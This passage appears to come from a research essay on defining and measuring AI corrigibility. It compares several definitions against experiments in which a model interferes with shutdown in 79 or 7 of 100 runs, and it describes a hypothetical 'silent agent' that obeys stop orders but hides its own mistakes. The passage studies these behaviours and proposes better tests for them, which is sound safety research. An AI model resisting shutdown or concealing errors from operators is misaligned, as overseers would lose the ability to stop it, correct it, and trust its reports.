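| Definition | Shutdown not mentioned: interferes in 79 of 100 | Asked to allow it: interferes in 7 of 100 | Told it has priority: no interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal list of 2015 | Fails | Fails | Passes on shutdown |
| Carey and Everitt's obedience | Unclear, because no person has asked it to stop | Fails, if the instruction counts as a request | Consistent with passing |
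| Nayebi's switch access | Fails | Fails | Passes in this setting |
| Thorstad | Passes, because no catastrophe is at stake | Passes | Passes |
| Share of runs without interference | 0.21 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| One underlying property | Doubtful | Doubtful | Some sign that people can correct it |

Carey and Everitt require obedience with probability 1, so a single disobedient run shows that a model fails, but no number of obedient runs can prove that it passes. A model that complied in all of 100 runs might still disobey about 3 per cent of the time. A graded definition suits such evidence better, but a score of 0.93 is less reassuring than it sounds. If a system interfered with shutdown 7 per cent of the time and operators needed to shut it down on ten separate occasions, the chance of at least one failure would be slightly more than half.

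If corrigibility is defined as a cluster that requires any four of five features, the experiment does not yet show whether the model is corrigible, because it measures only one or two of them. Someone would still have to test whether the model reports its errors, deceives its operators and accepts changes to its goals.

Adcock and Collier's distinction helps separate the two research teams' disagreement about measurement from their disagreement about the concept. The measurement question is whether the interference comes from a wish to survive, and the rewritten instructions provide much of the answer. The teams also differ on whether a corrigible system should need to be told that shutdown has priority, which depends on how corrigibility is defined. Under Nayebi's order of objectives it shouldn't, because protecting the off switch always ranks above the task. Under a definition that requires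 only obedience to clear instructions, the fault would lie with whoever wrote the instructions. Nayebi's answer seems safer for an agent with access to anything important, since people in a hurry often write unclear instructions.

A supporter of the single-property view would be more interested in what happened after the correction. A model that misjudged which instruction mattered more, then complied once someone explained, behaved much like the delaying agent that accepts being told to stop sooner. But the explanation was part of the instructions for a new run, so the model never had to revise a decision it had already made. A better test would let the model begin to interfere, tell it that this was a mistake, and observe its response to the next shutdown notice, preferably one with different wording.

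Even then, the silent agent could get full marks, because it stops whenever people tell it to. To catch the agent, a tester would have to let it make a mistake in one of the maths problems, give it a chance to notice, and see whether it mentioned the mistake before the computer shut down.
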